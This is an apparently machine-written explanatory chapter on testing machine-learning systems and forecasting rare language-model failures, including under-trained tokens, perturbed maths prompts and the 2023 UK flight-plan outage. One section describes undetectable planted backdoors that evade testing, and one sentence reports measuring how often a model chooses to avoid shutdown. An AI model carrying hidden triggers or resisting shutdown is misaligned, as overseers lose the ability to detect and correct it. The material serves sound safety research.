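One of the digit readers that Pei and colleagues tested was 98.59% accurate on ordinary images, yet the search found 1,968 disagreements for it from 2,000 seeds. The images that produced them differed from their seeds in brightness, but changes too small for a person to see can also fool good classifiers. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses geometry to explain how failures can be so rare among ordinary images yet so close to nearly all of them.

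A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, or 150,528 in all. Let each run from 0 to 1, and treat the photograph as a point in a space with 150,528 dimensions. Suppose that the boundary between right and wrong outputs is flat near this point and lies at a distance *d*. Now add random noise to every value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ = 0.1. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part is a single normally distributed number with the same standard deviation. The noisy image crosses the boundary with probability

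*P*(error) = 1 − Φ(*d*/σ)

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. If the classifier gets 1% of the noisy images wrong, *d*/σ is about 2.33, so *d* is about 0.23. The noise as a whole has a typical length of σ√*n*, where *n* is the number of dimensions. This comes to 0.1 × √150,528, or about 38.8. The nearest error is therefore about 167 times closer to the photograph than a typical noisy copy is. Noise moves the image a long way, but almost entirely sideways.

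A change of 0.23 spread evenly over all the values is about 0.0006 per value, less than a sixth of one grey level. A search using random noise is very unlikely to find such a small change, but a gradient gives the direction to search in.

Making the classifier more accurate on noisy images doesn't move the boundary much. If the error rate falls from one in a hundred to one in a million, *d* only doubles, from 0.23 to about 0.48.

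The calculation assumes a flat boundary, but real boundaries are curved. If the boundary were a sphere centered on the photograph, the classifier could get 1% of noisy images wrong even with the nearest error about 39 away from the photograph. A weaker result holds for a boundary of any shape. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about normal distributions, if 1% of the noisy images are errors, at least half of all the noisy images lie within 0.23 of an error.

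An invisible change that fools a classifier is poor evidence that the classifier often fails in ordinary use, where changes such as a smudge on a cheque are closer to random noise. A low error rate also gives little protection against someone who chooses the change on purpose, such as a forger who searches for a mark that makes the classifier misread the cheque.

### From failing images to faults

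Pei and colleagues warn against judging a generator by the number of failing images it finds, because a tester can make tiny changes to one failing image and get thousands more with the same cause. In a practical test from Dunn and colleagues, two failures show the same fault if one repair would fix both. If the bank adds short-topped 7s to its training data and the model then correctly reads a thousand 7s it used to misread, those thousand images showed one fault.

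The number of faults depends on the kind of repair. Two faults in the model may correspond to one missing check in the system, such as the comparison with the written words. Trying out repairs is also slow, particularly if each one requires retraining the model, so it helps to sort the images into groups first.

TopoMap, a method by De Vita and colleagues, does this sorting automatically by reducing inputs to short descriptions and clustering them. For digits, it reduces 784 pixel values to 86 numbers. TopoMap tries several ways to shorten and cluster the data, and trains a separate network to tell the resulting clusters apart. It keeps the version in which this network does best on the pair of clusters that is hardest to tell apart. The chosen map of the digits has 90 clusters, with thin slanted 5s, thick wide 5s and thick compact 5s in different ones. A tester who finds many failures in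 one of these clusters knows what kind of 5 to collect.

De Vita and colleagues tested the maps on six datasets with 388 defective networks. The planted defects included wrong labels, missing training data and a badly chosen learning rate. For each defect, they ranked the clusters by the share of inputs that the defective networks got wrong more often than sound ones. They added clusters one by one until the loss of accuracy was statistically significant, and compared the result with random sets of the same size.

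| Data | Clusters in the map | Share of test inputs needed | Chance that a random set of that size exposes the defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 90 | 2.5% | 42% |
| Small colour photographs | 40 | 5.0% | 74% |
| Speech recordings | 40 | 3.6% | 49% |
| News articles | 138 | 10.1% | 41% |
| Road images, for steering | 9 | 30.3% | 88% |
| Eye images, for direction of gaze | 27 | 4.0% | 99% |

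The researchers kept adding clusters until they had exposed every defect in the table, and they used their knowledge of which inputs revealed each defect. A tester with a new model wouldn't have that knowledge, so the experiment shows how concentrated the revealing inputs are, not how quickly a tester would find them. The concentration varies a lot. On the eye images, most defects made so many predictions wrong that almost any sample would have exposed them.

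DeepGini, a simpler method, picks the inputs on which the network is least certain, which requires access to the network's output probabilities. On the digits, 45% of the inputs it picked were revealing, compared with 25% in TopoMap's clusters, even though the researchers had chosen those clusters with hindsight. DeepGini's selections exposed 70% of the defects.

People don't always see what the images in a cluster have in common. De Vita and colleagues asked volunteers to sort images into pairs of clusters. On the digits, the volunteers tended to do well on the same pairs as the network, with a correlation of 0.74. On the photographs, the correlation was only 0.35 and not statistically significant, although the pictures' low resolution may partly explain this.

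A cluster also doesn't correspond to a single fault. On the digits, one cluster was among those needed to expose 68% of the defects, though the figure for the most useful cluster of photographs was only 27%. Very different training mistakes can evidently cause failures on the same hard-to-read images. A tester can use a cluster to decide which images to look at, but still has to make a repair and see which failures disappear to find out whether they have the same cause.

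## Language models: small prompt changes and the forecasting of rare failures

Test generators find failures but don't measure how often they would occur in use. This gap between testing and use is especially wide for language models. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that developers typically test with hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models answer billions a day. Such a test would almost certainly miss a fault that occurs on one prompt in a hundred million, but the fault would appear at least ten times a day in use.

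Researchers have found some text patterns that trigger failures. They have also tried to estimate how often a model will fail in ways that haven't appeared in tests, which requires assumptions about untried prompts.

### Tokens the model hardly saw in training

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token, the model learns a list of numbers called an embedding. Developers usually build the vocabulary separately, from a smaller collection of text, by repeatedly merging neighbouring pieces. A username that appears thousands of times in that collection can get its own token. If the username then hardly appears in the text that trains the model, the model learns almost nothing about it.

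Some tokens in a language model's vocabulary are rare in its training text. Land and Bartolo (2024) call these under-trained tokens in *Fishing for Magikarp*, whose title refers to a notorious example, SolidGoldMagikarp. A prompt that contains such a token can make the model invent things or produce garbled text. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the fault, because strings that are rare in the training text are usually rare in test prompts too.

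Land and Bartolo looked for these tokens in the model's weights. A token's input embedding changes mainly when the token occurs in the training text. Many developers also shrink all the weights slightly at each training step, so the embedding of an absent token drifts towards zero. A very short embedding therefore suggests that the token was rare or absent in the training text.

Some models use the same embeddings to read tokens and to produce them. In these models, every training step also adjusts the embeddings of tokens that are absent from the text, and it pushes those that are never the right answer in a common direction. Land and Bartolo average the embeddings of some tokens that they know to be unused, call the result *u*, and compare the embedding *e* of every other token with it:

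distance = 1 − (*e* · *u*) / (‖*e*‖ ‖*u*‖)

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. The suspect tokens are those with the smallest distances.

To check whether a suspicious token was under-trained, Land and Bartolo gave the model a repetitive prompt that would lead it to output any normal token with high probability. If the suspicious token's probability stayed below 1%, they counted it as under-trained. They tested only the 2% of tokens that looked most suspicious. On OLMo, a model with public training data, they also tested the whole vocabulary of nearly 50,000 tokens and found 191 under-trained ones, of which 175 were among the most suspicious 2%.

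Under-trained tokens typically made up between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. Differences between models suggest that these tokens are more common when the tokenizer and the model are trained on different data. The developers of GPT-NeoX trained both on the same data, and Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 under-trained tokens in that model. OLMo uses GPT-NeoX's tokenizer with different training data and has more than 170.

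Once developers have a list of these tokens, ordinary software can easily remove them from a prompt before it reaches the model. Engineers who know where the defect is don't need to find it by random testing, as with the five wrong entries in the Pentium's table. Most other triggers leave no such obvious trace in the weights.

### Changed numbers

Prompts made of common words can also trigger failures. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 questions. Each template computes the correct answer for each new set of numbers, so the tester has an oracle.

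Most models did worse on the new versions than on the originals, although both required the same steps. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some original questions had leaked into the models' training data. They also argued that the models were imitating solutions they had seen rather than reasoning. The drop in accuracy was negligible for some models, including GPT-4o, then one of the strongest.

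They also divided the new questions into 50 sets of 100, with one version of each question per set, and found that a model's accuracy varied between sets. For one small model, Gemma2-9B, the best and worst sets differed by more than 12 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a gap of about 18 points on average if a model had an independent 80% chance of answering each question correctly. The spread shows that the model gets some versions of a question right and others wrong, as expected of any model that is right about 80% of the time.

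Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the 25 models, leaving out the closed ones. Their analysis allows for the fact that 50 versions of one question are not 50 independent tests:

log odds of a correct answer = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × variant + *β*₂ × *γ* + *u*ₜ

Here "variant" is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version, *u*ₜ is the difficulty of template *t*, and *γ* measures how large the numbers in the question are. In the simplest analysis, which omits *γ*, the coefficient *β*₁ differed significantly from zero for only 8 of the 20 models. Chance would produce about one such result in 20 tests. The other 12 models may still have a small weakness, because an experiment with only 100 original questions can easily miss a difference of a few points.

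The numbers in the new questions were also larger than in the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep them similar. Długosz and colleagues compute *γ* by adding the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in a question. A question with the numbers 12 and 250 has a *γ* of about 3.5, and one with 85 and 940 about 4.9. Allowing for *γ* explained the drop in half of the remaining cases. In those cases, the models may have had trouble with longer arithmetic rather than with unfamiliar questions.

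The prompt format also mattered. Długosz and colleagues tested the eight affected models with four other formats, two of which asked for a short computer program instead of a worked solution. For five of the models, the drop was not significant in any of the four formats. The pattern that triggers a failure can therefore include the instructions around a question as well as the question itself.

### Irrelevant sentences

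Mirzadeh and colleagues also added a clause that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer. This lowered accuracy by up to 65%, much more than changing the numbers did. The re-analysis by Długosz and colleagues did not cover these questions.

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for sentences that would cause errors when attached to any maths question. They targeted DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, which writes out a long solution before it answers. Because R1 is slow and expensive to run, they searched on a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3. GPT-4o altered a question, V3 answered it, and a judge model compared the answer with the correct one. If the answer was right, GPT-4o tried again, up to 20 times.

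The search found alterations that made V3 give wrong answers to 574 of 1,618 questions it had previously answered correctly. About 114 of the altered questions also made R1 answer wrongly. When the researchers checked the successful alterations by hand, only about 60% of the questions still had their original meaning. Test generators for images have the same problem.

Rajeev and colleagues chose three sentences from the valid cases that fit any question: advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings, the fact that cats sleep for most of their lives, and a question suggesting a wrong answer. They added each to 225 new problems and ran R1 and a smaller model trained on R1's outputs. The table shows the models' error rates as multiples of their rates on the unaltered problems, assuming that the sentences are numbered in the order of the examples.

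| Added sentence | DeepSeek R1 | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to save money | 1.7 | 1.94 |
| Fact about cats | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| Suggested wrong answer | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| Any of the three | 3.0 | 2.83 |

On these figures, the fact about cats made no difference to R1 and raised the smaller model's error rate by about a quarter, although the abstract says that it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. The suggested wrong answer had a clearer effect on R1, but the numbers are small. With all three sentences combined, R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, or from about 3 of the 225 problems to about 10.

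The combined figure is also hard to interpret because it counts a problem as failed if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer. If the error rate for a single attempt is 1.5%, three independent attempts at the unaltered problem would produce at least one error 4.4% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, since a model's errors tend to fall on the same hard problems. Even so, a fair comparison would give the model three attempts at the unaltered problem.

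The added sentences also made the answers longer. For 28% of the altered prompts, R1's response was more than 1.5 times its original length. For OpenAI's o1, the figure was 26.4%. A correct answer can still be a failure if it exceeds the system's time limit or budget.

Small prompt changes affect reasoning models too. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test, RoR-bench, in which changing the numbers clearly lowered performance. It also describes an experiment in which reasoning models that had answered correctly did worse after someone expressed doubt about the answer.

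### Results from 2026

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reuses the 100 questions behind GSM-Symbolic and changes them in several ways, at increasing strength. Only GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed when the prompt contained distracting text. The stronger models handled most changes of wording and format. This suggests that the large drops of 2024 occurred partly because the models available then were weaker.

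*GSM-SEM* (2026) is less encouraging. It tested 14 models on altered GSM8K questions, and accuracy dropped significantly for 11 to 14 of them, depending on how strictly the researchers filtered the questions. Grok 3's accuracy fell by 1.1% with no filter, which was not significant, and by 14% with the strictest filter. Llama 4 Maverick's drop ranged from 1.4% to 12.4%. The altered questions differ from the originals in meaning as well as wording, so some may simply be harder. Grok 3 and Llama 4 Maverick both date from 2025, and stronger models have since appeared.

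As models improve, a test set of this size becomes less informative. By the rule of about 3/*p* tests, a model that answers all 5,000 questions correctly could still fail on one in 1,700. A developer who expects millions of prompts needs another way to estimate the remaining failure rate.

### Giving every prompt a score

A digit reader always gives the same output for the same image, so an image is either in the failure region or outside it. A language model usually chooses each token at random, according to probabilities it computes, so the same prompt can produce a harmless answer 999 times and a harmful one the next time.

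Jones and colleagues use this randomness to get more information from a test. For each prompt *x*, they measure what they call the elicitation probability, *p*(*x*), which is the probability that the model produces the unwanted output. A prompt that passes an ordinary test may have *p*(*x*) of one in a thousand or one in a trillion, and the difference matters for a forecast.

A tester can calculate the probability of one exact unwanted sentence in a single pass through the model, by multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to the sentence's successive tokens. This works even if the probability is as small as one in a trillion, but it misses other sentences with the same meaning. To include them, the tester has to generate many answers to each prompt and count the unwanted ones, which takes far more computation.

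The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Convert each probability into a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*).
2. Take the ten prompts with the highest scores.
3. Fit a straight line to log *S*(*ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*, where *S*(*ψ*) is the share of prompts with a score above *ψ*.
4. Extend the line to the score that only one in *n* prompts exceeds, where *n* is the number of prompts expected in use.

Setting *S* equal to 1/*n* gives the forecast score and, by reversing step 1, the forecast probability:

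*Q*(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*

*p*(*n*) = exp(−exp(−*Q*(*n*)))

The slope *a* is negative because fewer prompts have higher scores. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which the line is approximately straight at high scores.

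### A worked example

Suppose the bank adds a chatbot to its website, and the unwanted output is a promise to refund a fee the customer owes. The engineers collect 1,000 prompts from a trial and calculate the probability of this promise for each. The highest probability is 1 in 10,000, and the tenth highest is 1 in a million. If they generated one answer to each prompt, they would almost certainly see no such promise.

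The tenth-highest prompt, with a score of −2.63, marks the top 1% of the sample, and the highest, with a score of −2.22, marks the top 0.1%. If we assume for simplicity that all ten scores lie on the line through these two points, *a* is about −5.68 and *b* about −19.5. For 100,000 prompts, *Q* is then about −1.41 and *p* about 0.017, or 1 in 60.

When the share of prompts fell from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, the probability rose from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrank by a third. On this line, the exponent shrinks by a third of its current size each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

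| Number of prompts | Exponent | Forecast probability for the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | −1.19 | 1 in 15 |

The forecast depends heavily on a few prompts. If the highest probability in the trial had been 1 in 32,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 1 in 340 instead of 1 in 60. Fitting all ten points, instead of drawing a line through two as here, makes the forecast less sensitive to individual prompts, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of test prompts still affects it.

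The worst prompt isn't the only concern. If the bank receives *n* prompts, and the chatbot answers each once, the probability of at least one wrongly promised refund is

1 − (1 − *p*(*x*₁)) × (1 − *p*(*x*₂)) × … × (1 − *p*(*x*ₙ))

Even if each of 100,000 prompts had only a 1 in 100,000 probability of producing a failure, the chance of at least one failure would be about 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk and the number of prompts whose probability of failure is above a chosen threshold, such as 50%.

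### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues forecast how often a model would give information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The researchers made forecasts from samples of 100, 500 or 1,000 prompts and compared them with the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts, which is 10 to 900 times as many as in the sample. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both before safety training.

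The tail method's forecast for the worst prompt was off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores was off by 2.4 powers of ten, a factor of about 250. The tail method also underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. An underestimate may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

The tail forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time. If the average error covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. A typical forecast was therefore much better than the average error suggests, but a developer cannot tell in advance which forecasts will be badly wrong.

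Forecasts of how many prompts would exceed a threshold were more accurate. They were off by an average factor of 6 to 7 (0.76 to 0.84 orders of magnitude), compared with at least 2,000 for forecasts based on the bell curve.

Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, generating at least 100 answers to each prompt and searching them for keywords. The probabilities in this test were larger, and the average error was only 0.17 powers of ten. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. In a third experiment, they varied the developer's instructions to a model and forecast how often it would choose options such as avoiding a shutdown. The forecasts were again fairly accurate, but the model was only answering multiple-choice questions, and it may act differently when it can write freely or use tools.

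These tests all used far fewer prompts than the billions that a popular model receives. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion spans six powers of ten, and Jones and colleagues tested at most three. They expect the same line to continue over the larger range, reasoning that a billion is only a little further along a logarithmic scale.

### Probabilities too small to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simpler version of the problem in which they could measure the true probability. Their models always output the most probable token, so only the prompts were random. They picked a target token and estimated the probability that a random prompt would make the model output it.

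The models were tiny, with one, two or four layers. Wu and Hilton ran each on about 4.3 billion random prompts of eight kinds, such as strings of English words or pieces of computer code. They then chose tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would miss most of these tokens.

Importance sampling draws prompts from a different distribution that makes the target output more likely, then corrects for the change. If *P*(*x*) is the original probability of a prompt and *R*(*x*) its probability under the new distribution, each target output counts as *P*(*x*)/*R*(*x*). Suppose the model outputs the target when, and only when, the prompt contains one particular word, which occurs in one prompt in a million. A tester draws 1,000 prompts from a distribution that includes the word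 in one prompt in ten, and gets about 100 target outputs. Each counts as 0.00001, so they add up to about 0.001, and dividing by 1,000 prompts gives the correct probability, one in a million.

Wu and Hilton chose the new distribution by using gradients to find the tokens that make the target more likely. Their method is much like the search for failing images, but the correction turns the successes into a probability.

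The other type of method, activation extrapolation, can estimate the probability of a target output without finding a prompt that produces it. It uses the activations, the numbers that the model computes just before it chooses a token. In the better of two versions, the tester runs the model on *n* prompts and splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts. The tester then combines every first part with every second part, which gives *n*² artificial cases, and counts how many would produce the target. With 65,536 prompts, this gives about 4.3 billion cases. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

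Importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation at all three model sizes. Wu and Hilton still see a use for activation extrapolation, because searching for inputs that cause a failure can be infeasible. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles any input into a 256-bit number. Nobody can find an input that produces a particular number in any reasonable time, so importance sampling would estimate the probability of that number as zero. But the outputs look random, so a good estimate is 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

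### Why the ranking changed in 2026

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, retested the methods on the same three models. Importance sampling often found no successful prompt for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had corrected such estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, but a tester with a real model wouldn't know those probabilities, because they are what the test is meant to estimate.

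Parulekar and Liu added a method based on splitting, which breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, if one set of activations in ten reaches a first level, one in ten of those reaches a second level, and so on up to a sixth, the probability of the rare event is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. At each level, the method discards the activations that fall short, copies the rest and varies the copies slightly. The variations follow an assumed distribution of activations, so the estimate is wrong if real activations follow a different one.

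The ranking now depended on how the researchers scored the errors. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting was as good as or better than activation extrapolation at every model size. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, activation extrapolation did better, because it tends to overestimate. Wu and Hilton's own measure of error is of the second kind:

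loss = *p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1

where *p* is the true probability and *q* the estimate. An estimate ten times too low gives a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high gives only 1.4. This is reasonable for a catastrophic failure. For the bank's chatbot, a false alarm that delays the release by months may cost more than a few mistaken refunds.

All these comparisons used models with at most four layers and single-token outputs. Parulekar and Liu also describe work from 2026 that is closer to practical use. Angell and colleagues, for example, estimate how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. They alter the model's activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, then use importance sampling to correct for the change. Jones and colleagues had suggested using importance sampling to estimate the probabilities for their forecasts with less computation, so the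 two methods could work together.

### When the prompts in use are different

Jones and colleagues drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source. They suggest developers could do the same by testing on past conversations or running a small trial, but they did not test what happens when the prompts change.

A developer has good reason to expect users' prompts to change after a trial. Suppose a customer of the bank finds a wording that makes the chatbot promise a refund half the time, and posts it online. If 1% of the next 100,000 prompts copy it, the bank can expect about 500 promised refunds. The trial of 1,000 prompts would not have revealed this risk, because nobody had written the prompt yet. The sentences that Rajeev and colleagues found could spread in the same way, since they can be added to any maths question.

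A developer can reduce this problem by repeating the forecast with recent prompts. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest probability seen so far as a warning sign. If it rises from one in a million to one in a thousand over several weeks, the developer has time to act. This works for gradual changes, but a wording that spreads within hours may cause many failures before anyone updates the forecast.

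### When the tail has a separate cluster

The forecast also assumes that the most dangerous prompts continue the pattern of the ten highest scores in the test. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 contains an under-trained token that always makes the chatbot promise a refund. A test of 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of including no such prompts. If it includes none, the engineers fit the line to ordinary prompts and forecast that the highest probability of a refund promise on any of 100,000 prompts will be 1 in 60. But about ten of those prompts will contain the token, and the chatbot will promise a refund in response to each of them.

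Extreme value theory doesn't rule this out. It describes what happens when the sample is large enough, but a tester can't work out from the theory alone how large that is. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail. When they estimated probabilities by generating many answers, many but not all of their plots were close to a straight line.

A tester can look for some clusters directly. Land and Bartolo's method would reveal the under-trained token, and the bank could then remove it from every prompt. But the tester must suspect the right kind of trigger, and somebody who plants a trigger will try to choose one that no tester suspects.

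### Planted triggers

A planted trigger, or backdoor, is a pattern that someone with control over training builds into a model to make it misbehave on command. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can detect some backdoors in classifiers just by giving the classifier inputs and observing its outputs. "Efficient" excludes tests that would take impossibly long, such as trying every input. For certain training methods, the result holds even if the tester can examine the weights and the training data.

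This limits forecasting as well as testing. A forecast computed from a model's outputs on test prompts is an efficient test. If it reliably predicted a higher risk for the model with the backdoor, a tester could use it to detect the backdoor, which the proof rules out. The proof concerns classifiers, so it doesn't directly cover language models, but it gives no reason to expect a longer list of test prompts to solve the problem.

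The first part of the result does not apply to estimating from activations, because the tester looks inside the model. Wu and Hilton hope that such methods might eventually detect a model that behaves well in tests and badly in use. They propose choosing a distribution of test prompts wide enough to give every possible prompt some small probability, then estimating how often the model would do something catastrophic. But the second part of the result shows that full access to a model is not always enough, and Wu and Hilton tested their methods only on tiny models without backdoors.

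Even a perfect estimate could mislead the developer. If ordinary users never type the trigger, the probability of failure under the operational profile is practically zero, but someone who knows the trigger can use it at any time, like the forger with the cheque reader.

The bank can limit the damage without finding the trigger. Ordinary software can check every promised refund against the account and block those the customer isn't entitled to, whether a planted trigger, an under-trained token or bad luck led the chatbot to make the promise. A second language model would be a weaker check because it might share the first one's errors. The software is easy to write for refunds because the bank has rules for who should get one, but no simple rule separates good medical or legal advice from bad.

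## The 2023 UK air traffic failure: when the backup shares the fault

A backup gives little protection if it fails on the same inputs as the system it replaces. On 28 August 2023, a single flight plan stopped both the computer that processed flight plans and its backup at NATS, the company that controls air traffic over most of the UK. The software had no learned component, so engineers could trace the failure step by step. Designers who use one learned model to check another face the same problem, but finding the mistakes that the two models share is much harder.

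### Two waypoints called DVL

Airlines describe a route as a series of named points called waypoints. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) estimates that over 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a code with at least one other. The plan that caused the failure was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. Its route passed two waypoints with the code DVL, Devils Lake in North Dakota and Deauville in northern France, which are about 4,000 nautical miles apart.

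The plan was valid. Eurocontrol, the organisation that distributes flight plans in Europe, accepted it and added more waypoints. The file it sent to NATS contained both the airline's original list and the longer one. The NATS software had to extract the UK part of the route for air traffic controllers. According to the preliminary report by NATS (2023), it worked like this:

1. It used the longer list to find where the flight would enter and leave UK airspace. These points were APSOV and SITET.
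2. It looked for APSOV in the airline's list and found it.
3. It looked for SITET in the airline's list, but SITET was one of the waypoints that Eurocontrol had added.
4. It tried the next waypoint on the longer list, ETRAT, which was also missing from the airline's list.
5. It tried the next one, DVL, meaning Deauville. The airline had not listed Deauville, but it had listed Devils Lake, so the software found a match.
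6. It tried to extract the route from APSOV to DVL. In the airline's list DVL came long before APSOV, so the flight seemed to leave UK airspace before entering it.

The software then shut itself down to avoid sending wrong data to controllers. The backup had its own power supply and data feed and stood in a different room, but it ran the same program. It took over, processed the same plan and shut down too. All this took less than 20 seconds.

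### Nearly six hours without automatic processing

Automatic processing stopped at 08:32 and resumed at 14:27. In between, staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, compared with the 700 to 800 that the software handled at busy times. NATS had four hours of flight plans stored, but these went out of date as flights changed, so it restricted the number of flights from 11:00 to 18:03. No safety incidents resulted. The Civil Aviation Authority estimates that the failure affected over 700,000 passengers, about 300,000 of them through cancellations. The review puts the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

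Restarting the software didn't help because another system held the incoming plans in a queue and removed each one only when the flight plan software had finished with it. After every restart, the software received the same plan and shut down again. NATS called the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, about four hours after the failure began. The manufacturer's engineers soon realised that one message was causing the shutdowns and had it moved to a separate queue.

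### What 15 million flight plans had shown

The system had processed over 15 million flight plans since 2018 without losing both computers. Ruling out a failure rate above *p* with 95% confidence takes about 3/*p* tests without a failure, so this record rules out only rates above one in 5 million. At the average of about 8,300 plans a day that NATS received, a system with that failure rate would shut down about every 20 months.

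The failure required an unusual combination of six conditions, which the final report by NATS lists. If any one of them had been absent, the software would have processed the plan normally. For example, the airline's list had to include Devils Lake but neither Deauville nor the point where the flight left UK airspace.

The software had also changed during those five years. In 2024 a NATS engineer ran the plan through the original 2018 version, which detected that the result made no sense, passed the plan to staff and continued processing the others. Frequentis Comsoft had rewritten this part of the program in 2021 to support a new way of routing flights in the upper airspace controlled from Prestwick, and the new version lacked the check. NATS did not know that the check had existed or that it was missing from the new version.

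The 2021 version correctly handled more than 400,000 test plans, including some with duplicate waypoints. But if only one plan in 15 million has the dangerous combination, that many tests have less than a 3% chance of including one. NATS still quotes 15 million plans to show how rare the failure was, because no plan with this combination arrived before 2021 either. This is a reasonable estimate of how often the combination occurs, but the plans processed before 2021 are not evidence that the rewritten program worked.

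NATS's design document described how to handle duplicate waypoints, but Frequentis Comsoft left that logic out of the code by mistake. This weakens both companies' claim that tests could not reasonably have revealed the problem. The review panel said it would have expected tests to confirm that the code matched the design. A programmer could also have written a check that the exit comes after the entry without foreseeing the six conditions, and the check would catch a wrong order whatever caused it.

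### Could the backup have skipped the plan?

The panel argued that the system should have set the plan aside and continued. NATS replied that the software couldn't tell whether the problem affected one plan or many, and that the error had stopped it from passing the plan to staff. Frequentis Comsoft pointed out that later messages often update earlier ones, so losing one message could corrupt others. These are real difficulties, but the 2018 version had overcome them. The manufacturer agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have prevented the backup from receiving a plan that had just shut down the main computer.

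NATS was right that skipping plans without limit would be dangerous. If the software itself were damaged, it might reject one plan after another and leave controllers without data on many aircraft. One solution would be to let the software pass up to ten rejected plans an hour to staff, who can enter 60 an hour by hand, and shut down only if it rejects more than ten.

The backup was mainly meant to take over if the hardware failed. An identical copy works well for this because two machines rarely break at the same moment. But it does not protect against a fault in the program, because both machines run the same program. Similarly, a second Waymo car hit the towed pickup because it had the same software as the first.

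The usual remedy is design diversity, which means building the backup differently in the hope that it will fail on different inputs. NATS does this for its most critical systems, such as radar and radio, but told the panel that the main obstacle was the cost of developing and approving a second program. The panel recommended that NATS review its policy. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Recommendations from the Independent Review of NERL’s August 2023 Flight Planning System* (2025) marks this recommendation as complete but does not report what the review found. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Addendum* (2026) reports that all 34 of the panel's recommendations are complete or part of continuing work.

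### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Design diversity would be very effective if differently built programs failed independently. Two programs that each fail on one input in a thousand would then fail together on one in a million. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in 1986. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against an incoming object. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million random inputs and compared its output with a reference program's.

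The versions were quite reliable. Six never failed, and the average version failed on about 700 inputs. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on roughly 130 inputs. They did so on 1,255, and on two of these inputs eight versions failed at once. Several programmers had made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but loses too much precision on a computer.

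This result disproves independence, but design diversity can still help. The published counts imply that in a majority vote among three versions, at least two would fail on about 37 inputs in a million, on average. That is 19 times lower than the average single version's failure rate, although independent failures would have made it several hundred times lower. The programmers were students and the program was small, so the exact figures may not apply to industrial software.

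### Why separate teams fail together

Eckhardt and Lee had explained in 1985 how teams that never communicate can still fail together. Some inputs are simply harder than others. Let *θ*(*x*) be the probability that a version written by a randomly chosen team fails on input *x*. Two teams that work separately will both fail on *x* with probability *θ*(*x*)². Averaged over the inputs that occur in use, this gives

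*P*(both fail) = mean of *θ*² = (mean of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

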